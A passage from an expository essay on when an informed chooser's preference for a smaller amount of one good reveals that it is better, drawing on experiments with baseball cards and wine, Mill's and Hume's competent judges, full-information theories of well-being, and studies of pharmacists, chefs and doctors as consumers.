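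In the replication, people who saw both options preferred the larger one less strongly than Hsee's students had. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.92 for ice cream, and 0.09 for dinnerware, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 SIPS conference talk about the replication, suggested that Hsee's explanation may therefore be wrong. At the least, putting two options side by side doesn't ensure that people will value the larger one more.

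### List's baseball cards

Hsee's students imagined their purchases. The economist John List tested the effect with real money in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), with dealers and other visitors at a sports card market. One bundle had ten baseball cards. The other had the same ten and three more in poor condition, which were still worth something. Some people bid for one bundle, others bid for both, and a third group chose between them.

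Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, repeated the experiment at a card show in Orlando, using the same cards without the professional grades that had shown their condition. The ten cards had a book value of about $15, and all thirteen about $18. In the auction, a randomly drawn bid set the price, and everyone who had bid more paid that price. A bid therefore affected whether someone won but not what they paid, so bidders did best by bidding what the cards were worth to them. People in the choice group paid $3 and took the bundle they preferred.

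Each auction group had between 28 and 37 people. The table gives their average bids and the results of the direct choices:

| Experiment and participants | 10 cards, alone | 13 cards, alone | 10 cards, together | 13 cards, together | Chose the 13 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, non-dealers | $4.86 | $3.06 | $3.72 | $4.52 | 23 of 25 |
| Alevy and colleagues, non-dealers | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 | 19 of 20 |
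| List, dealers | $3.20 | $2.70 | $3.09 | $3.45 | 13 of 13 |
| Alevy and colleagues, dealers | $3.52 | $3.36 | $3.21 | $3.48 | 15 of 15 |

Non-dealers who saw only one bundle bid much more for the ten cards than for the thirteen, especially without the grades. Dealers showed a weaker effect, and in the repeat their bids for the two bundles did not differ significantly when each was seen alone. This fits Hsee's prediction that the size of the cup would affect people in the ice cream business less, because they know what a given amount is worth. But people choose to become dealers, so dealers may differ from other traders in more than experience.

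Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, suggest a reason the extra cards lowered the bids. In four studies, they found that people average the parts of a bundle when they see it alone, but add them up when they compare two bundles. The three poor cards raise the total book value from $15 to $18 but lower the average from $1.50 a card to about $1.38. Averaging can't explain the ice cream result, though, since every ounce was the same.

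Direct choices were much more reliable than separate bids. Across the two experiments, 70 of 73 people took the larger bundle. The three who didn't may have made a mistake or thought the poor cards spoiled the set.

People were less consistent when the choice was hypothetical. Alevy and colleagues asked 89 people, many of them students, about contributing $50 or $100 to a conservation programme. One version would protect or clean up 500 acres. The other cost the same and added partial or temporary help for another 50 acres. When people saw both versions, 49% chose the larger one, 26% the smaller one and 25% neither. About a third of those willing to contribute chose less conservation for the same money. Some may have picked the smaller version because it always came first on the page. Still, an observer should make sure that people will get what they choose.

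### A worked design

Suppose an observer wants to know whether people who know wines X and Y think X is better. She invites them one at a time, on evenings when they have drunk nothing and don't have to drive. She hides the bottles and lets them taste a little of each wine. Then she pours the wine into identical glasses and writes the amount under each one. She tells them that she has already paid for all the wine and will pour away whatever they leave. She records their answers under numbers instead of names.

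Each person answers four questions, with all the options in view. The observer then picks one question at random and serves the glass that the person chose for it. Any answer could decide what the person drinks, but nobody drinks more than one glass. The larger amounts are big enough to notice but would not make most people ill.

The table shows how five people might answer. The second and third like the two wines equally, and the fifth thinks they taste the same.

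| Chooser | 100 ml of X or 150 ml of Y? | 100 ml or 150 ml of Y? | 100 ml of X or 100 ml of Y? | 100 ml of X, 150 ml of Y or 200 ml of Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks X tastes much better | X | 150 ml | X | X, or 200 ml of Y |
| Wants only a small drink | X | 100 ml | Either | X |
| Always takes the second-largest glass | X | 100 ml | Either | 150 ml of Y |
| Takes the more refined wine (X) unless the amounts are equal | X | 150 ml | Y | X |
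| Thinks it is right to support X's producer | X | 150 ml | X | X |

All five people take X in the main choice. The second question identifies the person who wants a small drink and the polite guest, and the last question tells them apart. The third question identifies the person with circular preferences. But the person who wants to support X's producer can give the same answers as the person who thinks X tastes better. Further choices between amounts of the two wines might never separate these two people, so the observer hides the bottles and makes the payments beforehand.

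Those precautions may not be enough. People who know the wines well may recognise X by taste, so its reputation or its producer's conduct could still affect their choice. They may also want to impress the observer, or to think of themselves as people who prefer good wine to a lot of wine. Others may like X because they drank it at their wedding, or avoid Y because it gives them a slight headache. The observer can't infer these reasons from the choices alone, but can ask about them.

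Someone who has been drinking Y all week may want a change, so the observer should repeat the test on another evening. Even then, the design does not control for ignorance or weakness of will.

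## What makes a chooser informed

Even if an observer hides the labels, pours identical measures and repeats the test on another evening, the chooser may still take the worse wine because they are mistaken about what is in the glass. Suppose someone likes Y better than X but wrongly believes that the Y has gone off, so they take 125 ml of X over 250 ml of Y. The choice is sensible given their belief, but it doesn't show that X is at least as good to them as twice as much Y, so line 1 of the argument is false.

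A mere suspicion that the Y is spoiled can have the same effect. Suppose the chooser likes the two wines equally, values wine in proportion to its amount, and thinks spoiled wine is worth nothing. If they think there is a 60% chance that the Y is spoiled, 250 ml of it is worth as much to them as 100 ml of unspoiled wine, so they take the 125 ml of X. Even someone who likes Y one and a half times as much as X will take the X if they think the chance is above two-thirds.

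### Choices depend on beliefs

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) argues that we can't infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. In an example he borrows from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but falsely believes that it is closed. An observer who inferred from their choice that both men prefer Pizza Bella Napoli would be wrong about Tony.

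Inferring beliefs also requires assumptions about preferences. As Hausman points out, even if Amy says that she believes something, we can conclude that she does only if we assume she wants to tell the truth. An observer who asks a guest what they think is in each glass must also assume that the guest wants to answer truthfully.

Sometimes the observer is confident enough about a person's preference to infer their belief from their choice. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) describes someone who watches a series of coin flips and, after a run of heads, accepts a lower payoff to bet on tails. It is much more likely that this person believes tails is "due" than that they prefer money won on tails to money won on heads. With wine, the observer doesn't know the preference in advance, so choosing the smaller amount could reflect either the chooser's taste or a mistake.

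Some philosophers still defend revealed preference. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists must take account of beliefs, but only in describing the options. On this view, Tony chose from the restaurants he thought were open, and Pizza Vesuvio wasn't one of them, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then didn't make the same choice, and that we can't tell by watching what either of them chose. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) answers a different complaint, that a preference can't explain a choice if it is only a pattern in choices.

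Thoma and Hausman disagree about what a preference is, but on either account an observer has to find out what the chooser thought was in both glasses before learning anything from the choice of the small one.

Correct beliefs aren't enough either. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given. Hausman avoids part of this problem by defining a preference as a total ranking, which includes everything that matters to the choice apart from beliefs and constraints. On this definition, the polite guest does prefer to take the small glass, but the observer wants to know how the guest ranks the wines, which is only one part of the total ranking.

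### Mill's judges and Hume's

Mill lets the majority decide where his judges disagree, but he requires them to have experienced both pleasures and to be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both. Someone with no sense of smell may have drunk X and Y for years without being able to enjoy what is good about either. Gibbs points out a further requirement, that judges should have habits of "self-consciousness and self-observation". A person who always drinks wine while thinking about work has plenty of experience but may never have noticed which wine they enjoyed more.

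Gibbs finds a similar argument in Plato's *Republic*, where the wise have authority because they alone have experienced every kind of pleasure and can also reason about it. In the *Rhetoric*, which Mill studied as a boy, Aristotle gives a riskier version, that the greater good is the one a better man would choose. To use this rule, an observer would have to know who the better people were before finding out what was good.

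In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gives five marks of a true judge of art: strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, delicacy is the ability to notice such small ingredients in a mixture and to feel pleasure or displeasure at them.

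Practice improves delicacy. Hume thinks that a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading a work hides its merits and faults, so a judge should read it more than once. Some showy works please at first but soon become tiresome. Drinkers might prefer a sweet, heavily oaked wine at a tasting but like its rival better by the end of the bottle, so an observer who records only first sips may get the ranking backwards.

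Comparison matters because people who have seen only crude paintings may admire them greatly. To avoid prejudice, judges have to set aside any friendship or quarrel with the artist and consider the artist's intended audience. Good sense helps them do this and judge whether a work achieves its purpose, which for a history is to instruct and for a poem is to please.

Saunders thinks it reasonable to assume that Mill had judges like Hume's in mind, but their requirements differ. Mill asks only for experience of the two pleasures being compared, while Hume wants judges who have compared many works from different ages and nations. The key in Hume's story of the wine cask proves only that the kinsmen could detect iron and leather, not that they could enjoy both this wine and another, as Mill would require.

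### Do the judges detect quality or create it?

When Hume says that the joint verdict of true judges "is the true standard of taste and beauty", he could mean that their verdict makes a work good, or that it is our best evidence that the work is good. The story of the key suggests he means the second. Hume says that if nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, but harder to prove. Saunders reads Hume the same way he reads Mill. For Hume, one work is better than another because it is better fitted to please the human mind, and the judges help us find out which one is.

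Hales (2007), in *Mill v. Miller, or Higher and Lower Pleasures*, asks whether expert judges desire a beer because it is desirable, or whether it is desirable because they desire it. He gives several reasons to reject the second view. We normally want things for the good qualities they already have. If experts' desires made a beer good, they would have no reason to want one beer more than another. And if they all decided that a cheap malt liquor was the best beer in the world, it would immediately become so.

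These objections are strong against the idea that experts make a beer good by declaring it good, but weaker against the idea that a good beer is one with the power to please people who know beer. On that second view, experts have reasons for their preferences, since they respond to bitterness, balance and texture, but those features make a beer good only because such people enjoy them. A defender of this view can also define the standard by experts' current tastes, so that a later change in those tastes wouldn't change which beer is best.

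*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) discusses one such account, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson's view that an artwork's value is roughly its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, whose sensibilities are developed enough to appreciate masterpieces fully. Riggle notes that the critics could "determine" this value by tracking it or by constituting it, and says that Levinson prefers the first.

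The difference affects how an observer should treat other evidence. If informed preference is only a sign of quality, a chemist who finds a contaminant in X could reasonably overrule a unanimous panel. If informed preference makes X better, the chemist could overrule the panel only by showing that its members weren't fully informed. The choice of panel matters more on the second view, because changing the definition of "informed" could change which wine is better, not just which one we believe is better.

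### Choosing judges by their verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes the objection that Hume argues in a circle. The best works are those that true critics endorse, but we seem to identify true critics by their endorsement of the best works. Peter Kivy pointed out in 1967 that Hume can escape the circle by identifying critics through the five marks instead. But then we have to judge whether someone is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, and each judgement may need its own standard.

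Hume replies that whether a person has good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact. We can test delicacy by putting a key in a cask of wine and seeing whether someone tastes the metal, and we can measure practice and comparison by asking how many wines they have tried. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are harder to establish, because people are tempted to see prejudice in anyone who disagrees with them. Hume himself says that we dismiss people who rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal, and call their taste "absurd and ridiculous".

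Mill's test is open to the same abuse. Suppose a hundred people have drunk two wines, X and Y, for years, and 55 of them prefer X to an equal amount of Y. An observer who is sure that X is better decides that 40 of the other 45 can't have understood it, and excludes them. Now 55 of the remaining 60, or 92%, prefer X, which might pass for Mill's "almost all". The exclusions give the observer no evidence that X is better, because an observer who was sure of Y could have used the same method to favour Y.

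Hales comes close to judging competence by preference alone when he explains, on Mill's behalf, that anyone who would rather have a Coors Lite than a fine Belgian-style ale is an incompetent judge. He also gives a separate reason, that such a person hasn't really tried both, since developing a discriminating palate takes time and effort. That claim is useful only if we can check it without looking at which beer the person prefers. Someone who has put in the time, can tell the two beers apart blindfolded and still chooses the Coors should count as informed.

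A panel can be biased even when nobody chooses its members by their verdicts. People usually spend years learning about opera because they enjoyed it early on. Those who disliked their first two visits stop going and never qualify as judges. A poll of everyone who knows both opera and musicals well will therefore include too many people who were always likely to prefer opera. An observer can reduce this bias by finding people whose jobs made them learn about both goods, such as theatre ushers or waiters who studied the whole wine list.

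### Tastes that training creates

Practice may help people notice what was in the wine all along, but it may also change what they like. Hume thinks practice makes judgement more exact, but he adds that a greatly inferior work "gives pain" to someone used to the best. Such a person has gained a pleasure but lost the one they used to get from ordinary things.

Lessons can change how much a person enjoys each good, which affects what we can infer when they choose the smaller glass. Suppose 100 ml of X gives a beginner 3 units of pleasure and 100 ml of Y gives 2. After a year of lessons, X gives the same person 4 units and Y gives 1. If pleasure is proportional to amount, 1 ml of X was worth 1.5 ml of Y to the beginner and is now worth 4 ml. Offered 125 ml of X or 250 ml of Y, the beginner would have chosen Y, by 5 units to 3.75, but now chooses X, by 5 to 2.5. The chosen glass gives this person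 the same pleasure as before, and most of the change in the exchange rate comes from their enjoying Y less.

An observer could test whether training reveals quality or creates a taste by teaching one group of beginners mainly about wine X and another mainly about wine Y, for the same length of time. If each group comes to prefer the wine it studied, the lessons probably created the preference. If both groups come to prefer X, it is more likely that X has more to discover.

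Hume relies on something like the second pattern. He says that many people with a weak sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, and that their conversion leads to others. He thinks fashion may favour a bad poet for a time but never unites people for long behind a rival to a real genius. If people regularly move from Y to X as they learn more, and hardly anyone moves back, that is some evidence that X is better. But people also move from not smoking to smoking more easily than back, so an observer has to ask whether they stay with X because they enjoy it or because they depend on it.

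### Going back to the lesser good

Mill knew that many people who love poetry when they are young settle for easier pleasures later, and he explained this as a loss of capacity. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies easily if someone's work and company don't sustain it. Such people take up lower pleasures because these are the only ones they can still get or enjoy. Since they are no longer equally capable of enjoying both kinds, they aren't competent judges, and their choices don't count against poetry.

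Mill's explanation, that people go back to the lesser good because they have lost the capacity to enjoy the better one, is surely true of some people. Someone who works fourteen hours a day may find after ten years that they can't concentrate on a long poem. But another person may have read poetry partly to impress their friends, and slowly learned that they enjoyed card games more. If the observer's only evidence for a lost capacity is that the person now prefers cards, an observer who accepts Mill's explanation is again choosing judges by which good they prefer.

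Separate evidence is often available. The observer can ask whether this person still understands a difficult poem, notices when a line is bad, and enjoys the poem once they have started. The observer can also look at what they do when circumstances change. If they go back to poetry after a month's holiday, lack of time probably explains the earlier choice. If they have time and still read well but play cards anyway, the observer should count them as an informed chooser who prefers cards.

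People's preferences may change with age without their becoming better or worse informed. Hume suggests that someone's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He calls such differences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can settle them. An observer who trusted only the fifty-year-old's preference, because it followed the most years of reading all three authors, would treat a change of temperament as a gain in knowledge.

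Weakness of will is another explanation. Hales says that he might read a Robert B. Parker detective story instead of a novel by Richard Powers, because the pleasure of Parker is quick and effortless. He agrees with Mill that this is a defect of character, but it may be a sensible decision if he is tired, since Powers takes more effort to read. The observer could ask Hales the next morning whether he wishes he had read Powers. If he does, the choice probably came from weakness. If he doesn't, he may still think that Powers is the better writer, but that reading Parker was the better way to spend that evening.

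### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers go further and define a person's good by what they would want if they were informed. Peter Railton proposed an influential version in 1986. He imagines someone just like you, but with complete and vivid knowledge of you and your circumstances, who makes no errors in reasoning. On his view, what is good for you is what this person would want you to want if they were about to be in your position.

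In Peter Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and clear fluids are what would be good for him.

Railton asks what an informed person would want for their uninformed self, because the informed person may want something different for themselves. A fully informed Lonnie has no use for a medical textbook, but the actual Lonnie might benefit from one. Similarly, someone who had learned to taste everything in wine X might take the small glass for themselves but want their beginner self to have the large glass of Y, because a beginner can hardly tell the difference.

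Such theories need someone who can compare the lives open to a person, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could do this. Reading reports about a life doesn't tell us what it is like to live it. But if the informed person lives each life in turn, memories of the earlier ones will affect the later ones. What it is like to live in an Amish community, to use Sobel's example, depends partly on not having experienced the alternatives. The person could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives, each with its own way of valuing things, would judge them reliably.

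Connie Rosati raises another objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate a life from the inside, a person needs particular traits and concerns, and the traits that suit one life may rule out those that suit another. A solitary monk and a popular entertainer, for example, notice and care about different things. Rosati argues that no one could have all these traits at once. And if someone could, they would be so unlike you that it isn't clear why their wishes should settle what is good for you.

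A defender can reply that we rarely need complete information. Lonnie needs to know only that he is dehydrated, and we can see that this fact improves his judgement without having experienced other ways of life, such as a monk's. This reply works when learning the missing information wouldn't change what the chooser cares about. It doesn't help with choices between whole ways of life, as in Mill's comparison of Socrates and the fool.

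Many economists who study mistakes respond to inconsistent choices by trying to remove the effects of error and recover the underlying preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach for relying on a psychologically and philosophically doubtful model in which each person has a rational agent inside. If someone's taste depends on how the options are presented, there may be no underlying ranking to recover. We can correct for Tony's false belief that Pizza Vesuvio is closed because we know what he would do without it. It is much less clear what would remain of an expert's taste for wine without the effects of training.

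### Experiences that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that change both what we know and what we care about. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches us something we couldn't have learned by reading about it. Having a child may do this too, and it can also change a person's deepest preferences. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can't choose in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like and picking the better one.

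She also imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they tell you that you can't understand what it is like while you are human. Vampires seem to meet Mill's requirement of acquaintance, because they have been both human and vampire, and they all prefer being vampires. But becoming a vampire may have caused that preference. If people who stayed human are equally glad they did, each group prefers the life it has.

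Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can form reasonable expectations about an experience without knowing what it is like. If most people similar to you were happier after making a certain choice, that is evidence that you would be too. This answers part of Paul's worry, since we can learn from testimony and statistics how satisfied people are afterwards. We still have to decide how much weight to give satisfaction that depends on a change in their values.

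Elizabeth Harman argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) that a teenage mother may love her son and rightly be glad she had him. It doesn't follow that she made the better choice at fourteen, because her gladness comes from her love for this particular child.

Richard Pettigrew suggests in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we should combine the values a person has at different times, giving each a weight. Suppose someone now values a childless life at 10 and parenthood at 4, but would value them at 3 and 9 after having a child. With a weight of 0.6 on the present values and 0.4 on the later ones, staying childless wins by 7.2 to 6. If we swap the weights, parenthood wins by 7 to 5.8. The method traces the disagreement to the weights, which someone still has to defend. Paul suggests that we can instead choose by asking whether we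 want to discover what the new life, and our new preferences, would be like.

Learning about wine transforms a drinker in a small way. Nobody can taste Y as both a beginner and an expert on the same evening, so no drinker can compare the two experiences directly. But an expert may remember enjoying Y as a beginner, and usually still cares about the same things outside wine, so an indirect comparison may still be possible.

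### When one person's expertise is evidence for another

An observer can check most of what makes a chooser informed. Before the choice, she can ask what they think is in each glass. She can test whether they can tell the wines apart by pouring three glasses, two of one wine and one of the other, and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 3 chance of being right once, but only a 1 in 243 chance of being right five times in a row. She can also ask how often they have drunk each wine, and whether they still choose Y over water. If they never do, they may no longer be able to enjoy Y.

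She should set these requirements before she knows which wine anyone prefers, and keep everyone who meets them. It also helps to follow a group of beginners from the start, including those who give up, so that the final panel doesn't consist only of people the lessons suited.

Even after these checks, what is better for the expert may not be better for someone else. It depends on why the expert prefers it. If an expert avoids Y because it contains a harmful contaminant, everyone has a reason to avoid it. Likewise, if a pharmacist buys a cheaper medicine because it contains the same drug as a more expensive one, customers without the pharmacist's training have the same reason to buy it.

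If the expert prefers X for its flavour, the beginner has to be able to taste that flavour or be willing to learn to. Hales describes a shopper, Jane, who can spend $30 on two cases of a cheap American pilsner or one case of Pilsner Urquell. The beer writer Bob Klein rates the American beer 1.8 out of 5 and Pilsner Urquell 3.5. These ratings are some evidence that Jane would prefer Pilsner Urquell can for can, particularly if she has agreed with Klein before. She can't infer from them whether Pilsner Urquell is worth having half as much beer, because a score of 3.5 doesn't mean a beer is worth nearly twice as much to her as one that scores 1.8.

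Unusual sensitivity can make an expert a worse guide. Hume admits that a very delicate palate may be "a great inconvenience" to its owner. People with unusually many taste buds find some foods bitter that others enjoy, so they might reject a wine for a fault that most drinkers wouldn't notice. Jane would do better to follow someone who used to like what she likes now and remembers whether they enjoyed Pilsner Urquell before they knew much about beer.

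She may also have reasons not to acquire an expert's taste. Levinson worries that people who all became ideal critics would have the same preferences and lose what is distinctive about their own taste. He suggests they could still differ over works they agree are equally good. Riggle doubts such differences would be enough, but points out that a practical reason to keep your own taste needn't show that the critics are wrong about art. Similarly, Jane might accept that people who know beer are right about Pilsner Urquell and still decide not to train herself out of enjoying a beer that costs half as much.

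## What experts buy for themselves

Pharmacists with a headache usually buy the cheaper medicine. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) compared what American experts buy with what everyone else buys. The choice was between *national brands*, such as Bayer aspirin, and *store brands*, which a chain sells under its own name, usually for less. The same money buys less of a national brand, so a shopper who chooses it is choosing the smaller amount.

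The purchases came from a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. From 2004 to 2011, 125,114 households scanned the barcodes of the groceries, medicines and other packaged goods they bought, on more than 77 million shopping trips. Panel members gave their current or most recent occupation in surveys in 2008 and 2011. The 2011 survey also asked them to pick the active ingredient in each of five brands of headache medicine from a list of six, or say they weren't sure. The average person got 59% right, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89%, and physicians and surgeons 90%. The observer can therefore tell who is informed without looking at what they buy.

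Bronnenberg and colleagues grouped products that matched on everything Nielsen recorded except brand and pack size. They kept a purchase only if panel members had bought both a store brand and a national brand of that product from the same chain in the same quarter, so the shopper probably had a choice. They then compared experts with other people who shopped at the same chain, in the same local market and quarter, and adjusted for income, education, age, race, household composition and home ownership. Income matters because richer households buy fewer store brands.

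National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but 9% in households where the main shopper was a pharmacist. After the adjustments, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand, and other health workers were 8 points more likely. Shoppers who knew all five ingredients were 19 points more likely to buy the store brand than those who knew none.

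Thrifty people may buy store brands and also read labels, so their knowledge may not be why they buy store brands. Occupation is better evidence because thrift is rarely why people become pharmacists. The gap was about as large (14 points) among people who weren't currently in paid work, which is evidence against free samples or staff discounts as the explanation. It fell to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among shoppers who knew every ingredient and fully agreed that store brands are just as safe. This suggests that pharmacists buy differently because of what they know and believe about the pills.

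Even the 9% may overstate how often pharmacists choose to pay for a brand, because the store brand is sometimes out of stock and other family members also shop. Among the 22 pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%.

### What buying the store brand shows

In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, so one Bayer pack cost about as much as three CVS packs. A pharmacist who buys the CVS aspirin has chosen the larger amount, which shows only that Bayer isn't worth about three times as much to them. This sets an upper bound on the exchange rate, but the pharmacist might still think Bayer is slightly better, or even twice as good.

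A pharmacist who pays $6.29 for the Bayer pack gives much stronger evidence. They could have bought the CVS pack and kept $4.30. Few people want 300 aspirin tablets, so the difference is better measured in money than in extra packs. The $4.30 works like Savage's bonus, the small sum added to the option that the chooser didn't take. If the pharmacist noticed the cheaper pack and still turned down the $4.30, they must think the Bayer pack is better.

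Pharmacists buy store brands 91% of the time, but this doesn't show that they think the two kinds of pill are equally good, because people often buy the cheaper option even when they prefer the other. *Gen Z's expensive drug habit* (Leake, 2025) reports a survey in which 60% of Americans said they would rather have the branded drug but bought the generic to save money.

Asking experts which good they prefer can help. In a survey described in GaBI Online's *Pharmacists prefer generic OTC medicines*, pharmacists considered 31 pairs of generic and branded medicines for treating their own symptoms. They preferred the generic 62% of the time and the brand 5%. Pharmacy Times points out that the pharmacists all came from one southwestern state and that the survey asked about preferences, not behaviour. Some may also have been thinking of price.

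Bronnenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether other shoppers overpay, and an upper bound on the value of the brand's advantage is enough to answer that. If a pharmacist won't pay $4.30 more for Bayer, its advantage is worth less than $4.30 to the pharmacist. A customer who does pay must think the advantage is worth at least that much. If the true advantage is the same for both of them and the pharmacist is right about it, the customer is overestimating it.

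It is harder to tell how much the customer loses. The customer wastes $3.30 if Bayer's true advantage is worth $1, but only 30 cents if it is worth $4. An observer could find out by changing the price and seeing when experts switch. Bronnenberg and colleagues instead assumed a particular spread of preferences, and from that estimated that the average household would gain $7.92 a year at current prices by choosing health products like a pharmacist or physician and food like a chef.

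### Chefs and the premium for food

Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. After the adjustments, the gap was 12 percentage points.

Bronnenberg and colleagues then extended the comparison to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink, including the headache pills and pantry staples. Pharmacists and physicians were more likely than others to buy the store brand in 34 of the health categories, and other health workers in 43. Being a pharmacist or physician reduced the chance of buying a national brand by about a quarter on average. Shoppers' knowledge of ingredients made more difference for medicines than for first aid and eye care. Contact lens solution was the only health product for which Bronnenberg and colleagues found some professionals recommending national brands because of quality.

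Chefs differed much less from other people when buying food and drink. They were more likely to buy the store brand in 148 categories and less likely in 93, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from zero. On average, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2%.

The next table gives estimates of what would happen if everyone chose like the experts while prices stayed the same. The experts are pharmacists and physicians for health products, and chefs for food.

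| Products (number of categories) | Price of national brand, if store brand costs 1 | National brands' share of quantity | Share if everyone chose like experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache pills (6) | 2.5 | 25.8% | 11.7% |
| Other health products (44) | 1.8 | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda (6) | 1.1 | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Other food and drink (235) | 1.4 | 57.5% | 56.5% |

How much we can learn from each row depends on the price column. A brand of headache medicine that a pharmacist turns down at two and a half times the price could still be much better, but a chef who turns down a brand of sugar that costs only a tenth more can't think it's much better. The last row gives the strongest evidence in favour of brands. Shoppers who chose like chefs would still buy national brands more than half the time, although the same money would buy about 40% more of the store brand.

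The chefs who buy store brands don't cancel out this evidence, because they may also think the national brand is better but not worth the extra money. A purchase can show that the store brand is better only if an expert buys it when the national brand costs less. National brands rarely cost less. When panel members bought both kinds of the same headache pill, in the same pack size, chain and week, the national brand was cheaper only 5% of the time.

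A choice between equally priced goods is weaker evidence of which is better, since the buyer may just be breaking a tie or taking advice. Kakehi and Nakajima (2025), in *Role of Pharmacists in Generic Pharmaceutical Adoption*, found that some patients choose an ordinary generic even when a generic identical to the branded drug costs the same. They link these choices to pharmacists' behavior, so the choices may partly reflect pharmacists' opinions.

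Chefs who pay for a brand may also be mistaken. They know that different brands of sugar are the same, but may never have compared two brands of biscuit without seeing the packets. *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders, 2020) describes blind taste tests in shops. According to Chicago Booth Review's *If you give people objective product information, will they switch?* (2017), the tests compared ice cream, yogurt and cookies. Only 44% of participants expected to choose the store brand, but 72% did. Their later purchases shifted towards the store brand, though this effect slowly faded.

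These were ordinary shoppers, and chefs might do better. But the result is a reason to doubt that people who pay more for a brand of ice cream have correctly judged its taste. If chefs tasted both kinds blind and then kept paying 1.4 times as much for the brand, their purchases would be much stronger evidence that it is better.

### Is a brand worth the same to everyone?

To infer that ordinary shoppers make mistakes, Bronnenberg and colleagues had to assume that a brand's true benefit is the same for experts and everyone else. They allow for a real benefit, since Bayer might have better inactive ingredients or packaging, or give people a sense of comfort. They assume only that everyone would be better off weighing such things as an informed expert does.

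They checked this assumption indirectly. If health workers had unusual tastes in medicine, they should also differ from other people in which active ingredient they chose and whether they took tablets or gel capsules, but the two groups chose similarly. Education or social standing alone can't explain the gap either, because pharmacists, physicians and nurses all bought more store-brand headache pills than lawyers did.

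Pharmacists and physicians also don't seem to be thriftier in general. They were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda, although there is less to save on these. Chefs are harder to explain, because they were 11 points more likely than others to buy store-brand headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge may carry over to medicine. It seems at least as likely that chefs care more about saving money than other people with the same income, in which case knowledge doesn't fully explain why they buy more store-brand sugar and salt either.

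Bronnenberg and colleagues also argue that any remaining differences in taste should work against their result, since physicians probably care more than most people about good medicine, and chefs about good food. This is reasonable if the differences concern quality, but it doesn't address benefits that experts don't need. Someone who has taken Bayer for fifty years may find the familiar box reassuring, while a pharmacist gets that reassurance from reading the label.

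The placebo effect is the clearest exception. If people believe that Bayer works better, it may relieve their headaches better. Suppose this extra relief is worth $5 to a customer who pays $4.30 more for Bayer, leaving the customer 70 cents better off. If a pharmacist explains that the pills are the same, the customer may lose the extra relief, switch to the store brand and be 70 cents worse off than before. The customer and the pharmacist were each choosing correctly for themselves, so the assumption of a shared benefit is false here. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't allow for this, and that drugs are known to have placebo effects linked to their brands.

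### Doctors as patients

With aspirin, we have to infer which choice is good from what the experts choose. In much of medicine, guidelines provide a separate standard. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) uses these guidelines to examine whether doctors get better care when they are the patients.

Frakes and colleagues used records from the US Military Health System, which insures serving members of the armed forces, their families and retirees. The records cover nearly 35,000 military physicians over about ten years. They compared the physicians with other officers, and physicians' families with other officers' families. They included only people in one insurance plan, under which serving members and their families paid nothing to see a doctor. They compared patients at the same base in the same year, and adjusted for age, sex, race, pay grade, earlier use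 of health care and other illnesses.

The study covered both care that guidelines discourage, such as a chest X-ray before cataract surgery, and care that they recommend, such as statins for people with cardiovascular disease. Including both guards against a possible bias from doctors being healthier than other officers or simply disliking treatment, since either would lead them to get less of both kinds of care. If doctors were better at following guidelines, they would get less of the discouraged care and more of the recommended care.

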